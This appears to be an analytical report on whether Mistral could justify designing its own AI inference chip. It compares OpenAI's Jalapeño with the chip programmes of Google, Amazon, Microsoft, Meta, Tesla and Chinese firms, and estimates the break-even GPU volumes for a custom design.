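Vera Rubin is a more useful comparison, because Nvidia was starting to ship it in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out that OpenAI did not test against it. Shan and colleagues made the comparison using results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt but almost the same number per dollar. Vera Rubin was using speculative decoding and Jalapeño wasn't, so Jalapeño's cost should fall once OpenAI adds it. Vera Rubin's software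 was also at an early stage and should improve.

The best independent estimate is that a very well-funded first chip roughly matches Nvidia's newest GPU on cost, with a good chance of beating it later. That result comes partly from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. OpenAI told Axios that it has no plans to offer its chip to others (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026), so Mistral can't buy it.

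### Deployment, and the chips OpenAI still buys

In December 2026 Jalapeño is somewhere between testing and mass production. Tan said on 2 September that Broadcom had begun shipping it, and OpenAI expected to install a limited number of systems by the end of the year. The next goal was 100 megawatts, enough to power about 80,000 chips at 1.25 kilowatts each.

The plans for 2027 are much larger. VectorShift's transcript of Broadcom's previous results call, in June, records a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts that year, as part of 10 gigawatts by 2029. The 1.3 gigawatts would be about a million chips. If most of them arrive at the end of the year, as Shan and colleagues expect, some may not be running until 2028. Tan told analysts that late data-centre construction and the memory shortage could also delay installation.

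Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 memory in the second half of 2026, according to a Korean newspaper cited in Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026). That is 100 million gigabytes, enough for about 460,000 Jalapeño chips.

OpenAI may not have to buy all the chips itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft was expected to take 40% of them. Broadcom is also helping with finance by considering residual value guarantees for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). These guarantees normally cover some of the loss if the chips become worth less than expected, so they would make lenders less worried about hardware that few other companies can use.

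Even so, OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train its models, and it says it will also keep using accelerators from Nvidia and other partners for inference. Ho told Axios that Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras remain part of its supply, but did not give their shares. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says that OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. TechInsights expects OpenAI to use Jalapeño for new or very busy models where it is clearly cheaper, and as leverage when negotiating with Nvidia.

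### How such a project goes wrong

If the first samples have a fault that software can't work around, the company has to correct the design, tape it out again and wait for new samples. Jalapeño's first samples took between a few months and half a year to reach the laboratory, so a serious fault could delay a chip by about that long even at OpenAI's pace. The usual public signs of such a delay are a postponed production date and new orders for GPUs to fill data centres meant for the chip. A second stepping doesn't always mean that the first had a serious fault. OpenAI's B0 seems to be mainly an improvement, and the company could test software on A0 while it waited.

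When a chip's hardware works but its software is late, the company may publish good results for a few older models while it keeps serving its newest ones on GPUs. Jalapeño's public results partly fit this pattern, because they cover three open models and one fairly easy workload. TechInsights calls the software's maturity a weak point, while Shan and colleagues consider the software "already proven". They are right that OpenAI got new models running quickly, but serving customers for months without faults is a harder test. Anthropic still had problems with TPUs in 2025, after years of experience with the hardware. The best evidence that Jalapeño's software is ready would be OpenAI moving a large share of its live traffic to the chip.

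A third danger is that models change after the company freezes the design. OpenAI froze Jalapeño's RTL in 2025, about two years before most of the chips are due in 2027. The chip does 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI's future models needed 8 bits to give good answers, Jalapeño would take much longer to read their prompts. It would still run older models well, but OpenAI would buy GPUs for the new ones or move early to its second-generation chip.

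OpenAI has reduced this risk by making Jalapeño fairly general, so that it handles both stages of inference and works with matrices of many sizes. TechInsights adds that businesses build products around a particular model and keep using it, so chips suited to older models can keep earning money. OpenAI can also correct mistakes in later versions. Tan said in September that it was preparing to tape out the second generation and that work on a third had begun.

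### OpenAI and Mistral compared

Companies count tokens in different ways, so the table uses data-centre capacity as a rough substitute for token volume.

| | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.3 gigawatts planned for Jalapeño alone in 2027 | 54 megawatts at its two French sites; target of 200 megawatts by 2027 |
| Money | Perhaps $15 billion of chips for the 2027 capacity | Revenue target of €1 billion for 2026; €3 billion raised in September |
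| Chip staff | About 40 engineers in September 2025 | No design team announced |
| Design partner | Broadcom | None announced |
| Stage | Revised first chip in manufacture; second generation close to tape-out | Testing chips from other companies |

The $15 billion is a rough estimate. Tan said Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors to its large customers in the next two years, and linked this to about 30 gigawatts of capacity, which comes to nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the chips OpenAI plans to install in 2027 would cost about 13 times the revenue Mistral was aiming for in 2026, and more than four times what Mistral raised in September.

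The smallest difference is in the number of engineers. TBPN Digest put the team at about 40 two months before tape-out, which would be 4% of Mistral's workforce in May. But chip engineers are scarce, and Mistral would be competing for them with OpenAI and Anthropic. The 40 also don't include the engineers at Broadcom and Celestica who did much of the work.

Finding a partner could be harder. Mistral's entire target for 2030 is 1 gigawatt, less than OpenAI plans for Jalapeño in 2027 alone. Broadcom would have little reason to assign its best engineers to such a small customer or help it borrow, so Mistral would probably need a smaller partner. Samsung is another possibility, since it has a foundry and already owns part of Mistral, but it is in demand. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI manager in Seoul said OpenAI and Samsung were working together on "joint production and research" for OpenAI's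 next chips, although Samsung's exact role is unclear.

Mistral would also be starting late. If it began hiring in January 2027 and matched OpenAI's pace, it would tape out a chip in about May 2028, install the first ones in mid-2029 and receive large numbers in mid-2030. By then most of its gigawatt is supposed to be running, so it would have had to fill those data centres with other companies' chips.

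## Chip programmes at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Chinese developers

OpenAI's programme is too young to show whether a custom chip remains worthwhile over several generations. Google has designed AI chips since 2013, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had time to make at least two. Most of these companies took years to become competitive with Nvidia on cost, and some first made a chip that failed or was little used.

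### Google's first TPU

Google started the TPU because its engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition models on ordinary processors (CPUs). It set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and kept buying GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, verified, built and installed the chip in 15 months. The chip was running in Google's data centres in 2015.

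OpenAI needed about 16 months just to reach tape-out, but Google's chip was far simpler. It used ordinary DDR3 memory, and its main part was a grid of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, which together could perform 92 trillion operations a second. A server next to the chip sent it instructions, so the chip needed little of the control circuitry that fills much of a CPU.

Jouppi and colleagues tested Google's first TPU on six models that represented 95% of the company's demand for neural-network inference. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary Intel CPU and Nvidia K80 GPU, and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Much of the lead came from batching, which means processing several requests together. For one model, Google wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Within that limit, the GPU could batch only 16 requests and answered about 13,500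 a second, while the TPU could batch 200 and answered 225,000 a second.

A newcomer today shouldn't expect anything like this. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia replied in 2017 that its newer P40 handled about twice as many requests as the TPU. Nvidia has since built fast 8-bit arithmetic into all its data-centre GPUs.

Slow memory already limited the first TPU. The chip could fetch only 34 gigabytes a second, so it had to perform about 2,700 operations on each byte to run at full speed, five times as many as Trainium3. Memory speed limited four of the six models. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the same chip with the K80's memory would have been about three times as fast.

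### How the TPU changed for language models

Google's second TPU, from 2017, could train models as well as run them. Its high-bandwidth memory was more than 15 times as fast as the DDR3 in the first chip, and it used bfloat16, the 16-bit format that later caused trouble for Anthropic. It also had direct links to other TPUs, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip.

In 2016 Google's TPUs ran no transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. By October 2022 transformers made up 57% of the training on the fourth-generation TPU, according to Google's 2023 paper on that chip. Optical switches, which redirect light with tiny mirrors, could connect 4,096 of these chips and let operators rearrange the network or route around a broken machine.

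The seventh generation, Ironwood, came out in 2025 and is the TPU that outside firms have tested most. SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than two recent Nvidia GPUs, though Nvidia was cheaper at 4-bit precision. Google has since addressed this by supporting a 4-bit format in its eighth generation, which also doubles the speed of the links between chips, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

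With the eighth generation, Google also moved from a single design to separate ones for training and inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced the 8t for training and the 8i for inference in April 2026. The 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* added two more systems in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i Max as a system for very long prompts and conversations, and the 8tx as one for inference on confidential data. Google can release four systems in a year because it has enough work to fill whole data centres with each of them, whereas a small company would have to choose one and accept that it suited some of its work badly.

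Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. It doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. Google still buys Nvidia GPUs, mainly because its cloud customers want to rent them.

### TPUs for sale

Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2018, but for years it kept the chips in its own buildings. In July, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that executives said the TPU was starting to become a hardware business as well as a cloud service, although Google was keeping most of the chips for itself. Google's chips now also run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

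In October Oracle agreed to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027. Oracle says it will be the first big cloud company other than Google to do so. The companies haven't disclosed prices, capacity or which TPUs Oracle will get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Google says it made the deal because demand has outgrown what any single cloud provider can supply.

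The newest models seem to be aimed at buyers like Mistral. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reports that the 8tx and 8i Max are intended more for private data centres than for the cloud, and that they have x86 processor cores, the type in most corporate servers. The 8t and 8i use Google's own Arm-based processors to run the server. A European company could probably buy the newer systems and keep its customers' data in its own buildings, but it would rely on an American supplier for the chip and the compiler.

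### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip company, in 2015. Annapurna's first AI chip, Inferentia, was for inference and reached customers in 2019. Amazon used it for its voice assistant Alexa and said in 2020 that this cost 30% less than using GPUs. The first Trainium chip followed in 2022, the second in late 2024 and the third in December 2025. Amazon and its customers use Trainium for both training and inference, and Anthropic runs Claude on it.

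Amazon markets Trainium on price, and advertised the second generation as offering 30% to 40% better price-performance than the GPUs it was renting out at the time. Amazon sets the rental prices for both, so the comparison shows how much a customer would save but gives very little information about what the chip costs to make or run.

Business Insider reported in November 2025, citing an internal Amazon document, that the Canadian AI company Cohere had found the first two generations of Amazon's Trainium chips "underperforming" Nvidia's H100. This is relevant to Mistral because Cohere is a similar company, a model developer that sells mainly to businesses and can't spare hundreds of engineers to get the best out of an unfamiliar chip.

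The third generation does much better. Chen and colleagues found in November 2026 that, at every response speed, it delivered more performance per dollar than any other accelerator they tested except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The test wasn't fully independent, because Amazon submitted the results itself, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026), and Chen and colleagues thank Annapurna's engineers for helping to validate their experiments on the chip's internals. But the benchmark is public and replays real coding sessions, so it is much better evidence than an advertised price.

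Training is further behind than inference because researchers keep changing the structure of the models they train, so the software has to support a much wider range of operations. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, spent a couple of weeks on Trainium3 racks and liked the experience, but they ran into bugs and called the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They also report that Amazon assigns up to 80,000 processor cores to automated quality control, seven years after Inferentia reached customers, which gives an idea of the upkeep a chip needs after it works.

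Amazon says its own chips bring in more than $25 billion a year, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure seems to include the Graviton CPU and the Nitro networking and security chip, which aren't AI accelerators, so Trainium's share is unclear.

Amazon still buys Nvidia GPUs because its cloud customers ask for them. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said on 1 December that it had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

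Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Garman said it would have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit arithmetic speed, five times its memory speed and twice its memory. Memory speed matters most for decode, and the fivefold increase would bring it to about 24.5 terabytes a second. Before then, Amazon will have Trainium3SR, which speeds up decode by using SRAM, as Cerebras and Groq did.

Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 to companies outside its cloud in 2027. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, trace this to a December 2025 reorganisation that took Annapurna out of the cloud business and gave it its own profit-and-loss account. They expect Amazon to undercut chip companies that charge large markups. From 2027, Mistral may be able to put the chip in its own data centres instead of renting it through Amazon's cloud.

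### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. According to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*, the company intended the chip to power services such as its Copilot assistant. But by mid-2025, Microsoft was reportedly using Maia 100 only for internal tests.

The second chip, code-named Braga, was delayed by at least six months, and insiders expected it to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). The delay came mostly from staff shortages, high turnover among engineers and repeated design changes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*. TechSpot reported that some of the changes were new features OpenAI requested late in the design process. Managers eventually froze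 the design over the objections of some of their staff.

Braga came out in January 2026 as Maia 200, and development went more smoothly once Microsoft had a physical chip. Microsoft says in *Maia 200* that models were running within days of the first parts arriving, and that it went from there to a working rack in less than half the usual time. It also claims 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. It doesn't name that hardware, and Chen and colleagues don't include Maia in their public benchmark. The claim could still be true even if Braga was as slow as the insiders feared, because a slower chip can be cheap enough to offer better performance per dollar, as Trainium3 does.

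*Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Maia 200 now runs Copilot and that Microsoft planned to run GitHub Copilot and its Foundry service on the chip by the end of 2026. These are good places to start with a new chip because Microsoft controls the whole service.

Microsoft is committing much more to its third chip, Maia 300. It may deploy more than a million of them in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). Peddie says a full rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, so a million would need up to about 1.7 gigawatts, more than 30 times the capacity of Mistral's two French sites. Microsoft wants Maia to become its main source of inference capacity over time, but it hasn't disclosed what share of its work the chips will do or named any outside customers.

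The design suits decode because each chip can fetch 18 terabytes a second from memory, 2.5 times as much as Maia 200. Microsoft expects a rack to produce up to seven times as many tokens. Peddie points out that twice as many chips with 2.5 times the memory speed would alone account for a fivefold increase.

Nvidia has also improved its chips, however. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* that Maia 300's memory is about 20% slower than that of Nvidia's Rubin. That puts Rubin at about 22 terabytes a second, well above the 16 that Ma and Patterson's figures implied, so a newcomer has a larger gap to close than the earlier example suggested.

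Microsoft also says Maia 300 will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have challenged this measure. As with Jalapeño, the 40% figure doesn't show cost per token, and it is a forecast for a chip that isn't yet in production.

### Meta's MTIA

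For years Meta's biggest AI workload was the recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had dropped its first inference chip after a small trial deployment went badly, and in 2022 had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta then tried again with a family of chips called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), which it announced in 2023.

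Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, report that Meta's second MTIA chip cut the total cost of serving recommendation models by 44% compared with GPUs. Meta measured this itself, but on a chip already serving billions of users.

Meta cut its costs on recommendation by nearly half, partly by leaving out high-bandwidth memory. The chip keeps the data it uses most in a large store of SRAM and the rest in cheap phone memory, which delivers only about 205 gigabytes a second. It would need about half a second for each decoding pass with the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example. Each user would get about two tokens a second, which would make the chip almost useless for a large language model.

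Meta therefore had to design new chips for language models. In March 2026 it announced four more generations, planned roughly six months apart. The first, MTIA 300, was already being used to train recommendation models. The other three are mainly for generative AI, and the last two are due in 2027. Meta said at the time that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mostly for recommendation. It had reportedly just abandoned its most advanced training chip because of design problems.

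Meta hasn't relied on MTIA alone. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs and up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and it also uses Google's TPUs. Meta could write off one of its own chips because it buys more hardware than almost any other company.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla unveiled Dojo in August 2021 as a supercomputer for training its driving software on video from its cars. Tesla mounted 25 of its own D1 chips on each module and planned to join 3,000 chips in a full system. The D1 relied on SRAM and had no directly attached high-bandwidth memory.

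Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shut down the Dojo project in August 2025. About 20 of its engineers had already left to found a start-up, and its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving too. Musk wrote that the next version was "an evolutionary dead end" and that it made no sense for Tesla to develop two very different AI chips. The other is an inference chip, which Tesla has designed since 2016 and installs in every vehicle it makes. Dojo had a much smaller market, because Tesla needed only a few large training clusters and could fill them with Nvidia GPUs.

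Musk changed course again in January 2026, saying that work on a third Dojo would restart, this time based on Tesla's chips for cars and robots. Tesla finished designing the next of those chips, AI5, in April, and Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make its successor, AI6. In March, Tesla and SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, announced plans for a chip factory of their own in Texas, called Terafab. Such factories take years to build, and Musk's schedules often slip. Meanwhile, SpaceX runs its AI data centres largely on Nvidia GPUs and has enough of them to rent some to Anthropic.

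### Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance

Chinese companies began designing AI chips for the same reasons as American companies. Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip in 2018, and Alibaba followed in 2019 with the Hanguang 800, a chip for inference. Then, in October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It has changed the rules several times since. Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying the GPUs that Nvidia is still allowed to sell them.

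Mistral can buy GPUs, so a chip of its own would have to beat them. A Chinese company's chip can be worth having even if it is slower than Nvidia's and costs more per token, when the alternative is no chip at all.

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had delivered several hundred thousand of its newer accelerators by early 2026, many of them to outside customers. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed the chip roughly matching, on paper, Nvidia's H20, a GPU that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. Baidu switched on a cluster of 30,000 third-generation Kunlun chips in April 2025 and uses it for both training and inference. It has announced an inference chip, the M100, for 2026 and a more general chip, the M300, for 2027.

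ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the latest to try. Reuters reported in February 2026 that it was in talks with Samsung to manufacture an inference chip and wanted at least 100,000 that year. The reported talks also covered memory chips, which were very scarce, so a manufacturing contract could have helped ByteDance get those too. ByteDance called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. The company has also been one of Nvidia's largest Chinese customers whenever the rules allowed.

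Designing a chip only partly solves the supply problem. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making its most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, on US orders, and a month later the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. Chinese designers have had to turn to domestic foundries with older equipment, where they compete for limited capacity with Huawei, which supplies DeepSeek.

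### The programmes compared

The table gives the year in which each company first used or announced an AI chip of the kind discussed here. The results come from different tests, so they aren't comparable.

| Company | First chip | Latest chip | Main use | Known scale | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2015 | TPU 8 family | Training and inference | No total published | Ironwood: up to 50% more performance per dollar than two Nvidia GPUs (outside test) |
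| Amazon | 2018 | Trainium3 | Training and inference | Over $25 billion a year from all its own chips | Up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar (outside test, with Amazon's help) |
| Microsoft | 2023 | Maia 200; Maia 300 from 2027 | Inference | Possibly over a million chips in 2027 | 30% more performance per dollar than its other hardware (own figure) |
| Meta | 2023 | MTIA 300 and successors | Recommendation, then language models | Hundreds of thousands of chips | 44% lower cost than GPUs for recommendation (own figure) |
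| OpenAI | 2026 | Jalapeño | Inference | 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 | About the same cost per token as Vera Rubin (outside estimate) |
| Tesla (Dojo) | 2021 | Stopped in 2025; restart announced in 2026 | Training | Not published | None |
| Alibaba | 2019 | Zhenwu series | Training and inference | Several hundred thousand chips | Roughly equal to Nvidia's H20 on paper |
| Baidu | 2018 | Kunlun P800; M100 announced for 2026 | Training and inference | One cluster of 30,000 chips | None from an outside test |
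| ByteDance | None announced | In development | Inference | At least 100,000 chips reportedly planned for 2026 | None |

All of these companies have gone on buying or renting Nvidia's GPUs, as far as export rules allow. Not one has replaced them.

The successful programmes began with a large, steady workload inside the company. Google had speech recognition and search, Meta had recommendation, and Microsoft has Copilot. Amazon started with Alexa but later depended much more on its cloud customers, above all Anthropic. A big enough outside customer can therefore also provide this workload. Mistral has no single workload on this scale. Most of its customers run its models on their own machines, and Microsoft, the biggest buyer of its computing capacity, has been promised Nvidia GPUs.

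They also paid for several generations of chips. Amazon needed about seven years from Inferentia's launch to a chip that beat the GB300 in an outside test. Microsoft's first chip did little useful work, and Meta scrapped one. Google's first TPU worked well immediately, but it was a simple chip competing with GPUs that Nvidia hadn't yet adapted to AI. Mistral should assume that its first chip would disappoint and ask whether it could afford a second and a third. The €3 billion it raised in September also has to pay for GPUs, research and expansion.

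Mistral is in a better position on software and data centres. It develops its own models and serving software, already runs one large site, and can choose which chips handle a request without involving the customer. Similar control let Google, Microsoft and Meta move suitable work to a new chip gradually while GPUs did the rest. Tesla had it too, but Dojo still failed because Tesla had too little use for the chip and lost too many of the people who understood it. A rival could break up a team of 40 at Mistral just as easily.

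Perhaps the most important difference is that Google couldn't have bought a chip like the TPU from anyone when it started in 2013. Mistral can now approach Google about TPUs and, from 2027, Amazon about Trainium3. Both chips have matched or beaten Nvidia's GB300 on cost in outside tests, so a first Mistral chip would have to beat them too.

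## Whether Mistral runs enough chips to repay a design

A company pays for a chip design once, however many chips the foundry makes. It recovers that cost through the money it saves each time a custom chip does a GPU's work for less. The break-even volume is the number of GPUs the chip must replace for those savings to cover the design cost. Under plausible assumptions, Mistral's break-even volume could be as low as about 13,000 GPUs, or the chip might not recover its design cost at any volume. The result depends most on how good the chip is.

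### The break-even formula

Suppose Mistral would otherwise buy N GPUs, each costing g over its life. Its own chip costs a to make and install, and produces r tokens for every token the GPU produces in the same time. To do the work of N GPUs, Mistral would need N/r of its own chips. It would also have to pay F, the fixed design cost. The two options cost the same when

N × g = F + N × a/r

Solving for N gives the break-even volume:

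N = F ÷ (g − a/r)

The term a/r is the cost of enough custom chips to do one GPU's work. If it is g or more, Mistral saves nothing by replacing GPUs, so no volume can repay the design. A chip that costs half as much as a GPU therefore has to produce more than half as many tokens to repay its design at any volume.

### What one design costs

The fixed cost covers the chip design, the software and the system around the chip, such as circuit boards and racks. Published estimates often mix the three.

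The most useful estimate separates the cost of the chip from that of its software and peripherals. In a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025), industry sources familiar with design budgets put one version of a chip, in an ambitious programme, at $500 million. They said the necessary software and peripherals could double the cost. Jayaprakash, also writing for Reuters, gave a similar figure of roughly $500 million in August 2026, when Anthropic confirmed its chip plans. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who may be the same people, so the second figure only weakly confirms the first.

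Two other estimates are for chips on a 2-nanometre process, a generation newer than the one TSMC uses for Jalapeño. Arm, a British company, says a project can cost $500 million to $700 million, including software. Arm has a reason to stress the expense, because it licenses ready-made processor designs to companies that want to avoid some of it. The higher figure in Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* assumes a large chip from a company that has to develop every circuit from scratch. Start-ups usually license what they can and design only the parts that make their chip different, and Mistral would do the same.

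Manufacturing preparation is a small part of the total. A foundry prints circuits with stencils called masks, and HCLTech's *Generative AI and custom silicon* puts the cost of a 3-nanometre set at $20 million or more. SemiAnalysis' older *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* projected about $40 million. Either figure is less than a tenth of $500 million.

Even at an assumed $1 million a year each, a team of 40 engineers like OpenAI's would cost $80 million over two years, a small part of the $500 million estimate. Either most of the money goes to partners, licences, design tools and testing, or the estimate is too high for a company that keeps its team small. AI tools may be making design work cheaper, although the Reuters figure did not fall between February 2025 and August 2026. No AI company has published what it spent, so the best available figures are $500 million for the chip and $1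 billion with software and systems included, and both could be wrong by a wide margin.

Mistral could pay for a custom chip, although it raised its money for other purposes. The €3 billion it raised in September is about $3.45 billion at the exchange rate in AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026). The chip alone would cost about 14% of that, and the full programme about 29%.

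### A worked example

This calculation uses $500 million for F and $60,000 for g, roughly what Mistral borrowed for each of its 13,800 GB300s. It assumes that a is $30,000, which is generous for a newcomer, although Amazon's Trainium3 costs less than half as much per hour as a GB300.

At r = 0.8, enough custom chips to do one GPU's work cost $37,500. Mistral saves $22,500 on each GPU replaced, so the design pays for itself after replacing about 22,000 GPUs. At r = 0.6, the saving falls to $10,000 and the design must replace 50,000 GPUs to break even. At r = 0.5, there is no saving, so the design never pays for itself.

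Jalapeño suggests which value is realistic. In OpenAI's tests it produced about 0.83 times as many tokens as a GB300 on one model and 0.77 times as many on another. A very well-funded first chip, made with Broadcom's help, therefore reached about 0.8 against a GPU that was about to be replaced. A Mistral chip at 0.6 would be only a quarter worse than Jalapeño, but it would have to replace more than twice as many GPUs to repay its design.

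### Power and hosting

The formula so far leaves out what it costs to house and run the hardware. If h is the lifetime cost of power and hosting for a GPU, and k the same cost for a custom chip, then

N = F ÷ ((g + h) − (a + k)/r)

Digital Watch's *Dell joins Microsoft and Nscale on hyperscale AI capacity* describes a Texas campus with about 104,000 GB300s on 240 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the site. Over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $10,000 per GPU. If the building, cooling and staff cost another $10,000, h is $20,000. Some of this may be counted twice, because the loan behind the $60,000 also covers operation and maintenance.

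Data-centre costs depend mainly on power, so a custom chip that uses 60% as much power as a GPU would cost about $12,000 to host. The estimated power ratio between Jalapeño and the GB300 is close to 60%. The table shows how many GPUs the chip must replace under each assumption.

| Tokens per GPU token (r) | Hardware only | With hosting, same power as a GPU | With hosting, 60% of a GPU's power |
|---|---|---|---|
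| 1.0 | 16,700 | 16,700 | 13,200 |
| 0.8 | 22,200 | 28,600 | 18,200 |
| 0.6 | 50,000 | Never | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |

Hosting costs favor the custom chip only if it produces more tokens per watt than the GPU. At r = 0.6 and 60% of the GPU's power, the two produce the same number of tokens per watt, and the break-even volume stays at 50,000. If the chip used as much power as a GPU, Mistral would have to house and power more hardware for the same output, and the saving would disappear.

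Hosting may cost well over $20,000 per GPU. According to The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026), Mensch has estimated that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly $50 billion of investment. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, that comes to $115,000 each, almost twice the $60,000 in the example. Part of the difference is probably the higher price of newer GPUs, and the investment also covers buildings that outlast several generations of chips. But if hosting cost $40,000 per GPU, a chip at r = 0.8 that used as much power as a GPU would have to replace 40,000 GPUs to repay its design. One that used 60% as much power would have to replace only about 15,000.

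### How many GPUs Mistral might run

Mistral doesn't publish forecasts of its GPU numbers, only of its data-centre capacity. Linklaters says the 13,800 GB300s bring Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts. If they used all of it, each GPU would account for about 3.2 kilowatts. At the same rate, Mistral would have about 63,000 GPUs at 200 megawatts, its target for the end of 2027, and 314,000 at 1 gigawatt.

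These counts may be too low. Laurent notes that Mistral did not say what share of the 44 megawatts the GB300s would take, and it already had older GPUs. If the site holds 18,000 GPUs in all, as NVIDIA's figures suggest, each accounts for 2.4 kilowatts, close to the Texas figure. At that rate, Mistral would have about 82,000 GPUs at 200 megawatts and 409,000 at 1 gigawatt.

The Next Web also lists a separate 40-megawatt cluster near Paris, at a facility run by Eclairion. This is probably the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre, since Eclairion built that site and AFP counted only one operating Mistral site in July.

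A given power supply can run fewer of the newer GPUs, because chip designers have been putting more processing power into each one, which also makes it use more electricity. If the next generations needed 50% more power than the 3.2 kilowatts, Mistral would have only 42,000 GPUs at 200 megawatts and 209,000 at 1 gigawatt. Each GPU would also cost more and do more work, so it helps to state the break-even point in money as well. The custom chip has to replace about $1.3 billion of GPU purchases at r = 0.8, and $3 billion at r = 0.6. Those sums stay the same as GPUs get more powerful, provided the custom chip keeps the same percentage advantage.

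### The work a custom chip could not take over

A chip built for inference couldn't replace the GPUs Mistral uses for training. Mistral has not said what share of its GPUs that is. Training Large 4 took about 3,800 GPUs for two months, and researchers run many smaller experiments before a training run of that size. Less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

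The chip also couldn't replace GPUs that Mistral rents to others. Microsoft and Mistral describe the capacity behind their agreement as "a shared platform for training, inference and large-scale deployment", built on Vera Rubin GPUs. Neither company has said how large that capacity is. At Mensch's figure of $50 billion of investment per gigawatt, $3 billion from Microsoft would pay for 60 megawatts, nearly a third of the 2027 target. The capacity would be smaller if the payments also covered electricity and a profit for Mistral.

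AI laboratories are another group of tenants. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, Mensch said that they were "in sore need of compute" but that Mistral was giving priority to its own customers, whose use of AI agents was growing quickly. That helps the case for a custom chip, because Mistral chooses the hardware that serves those customers. If Mistral later had GPUs to spare and rented more to laboratories, its capacity would grow without adding any work for the chip.

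Some of the remaining work would require a fairly general chip. Mistral now offers open models from other developers, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 can handle prompts of up to a million tokens. These models bring more traffic to Mistral's data centres, but a chip designed only around Mistral's own models might run them poorly.

The table shows how many GPUs a custom chip could replace if all, half or a third of the fleet were available to it, using the hardware-only break-even volumes of 22,000 and 50,000.

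| Share available to the chip | At 200 megawatts | At 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63,000: enough at r = 0.8 and r = 0.6 | 314,000: enough at both |
| Half | 31,000: enough at r = 0.8 only | 157,000: enough at both |
| A third | 21,000: not enough at either | 105,000: enough at both |

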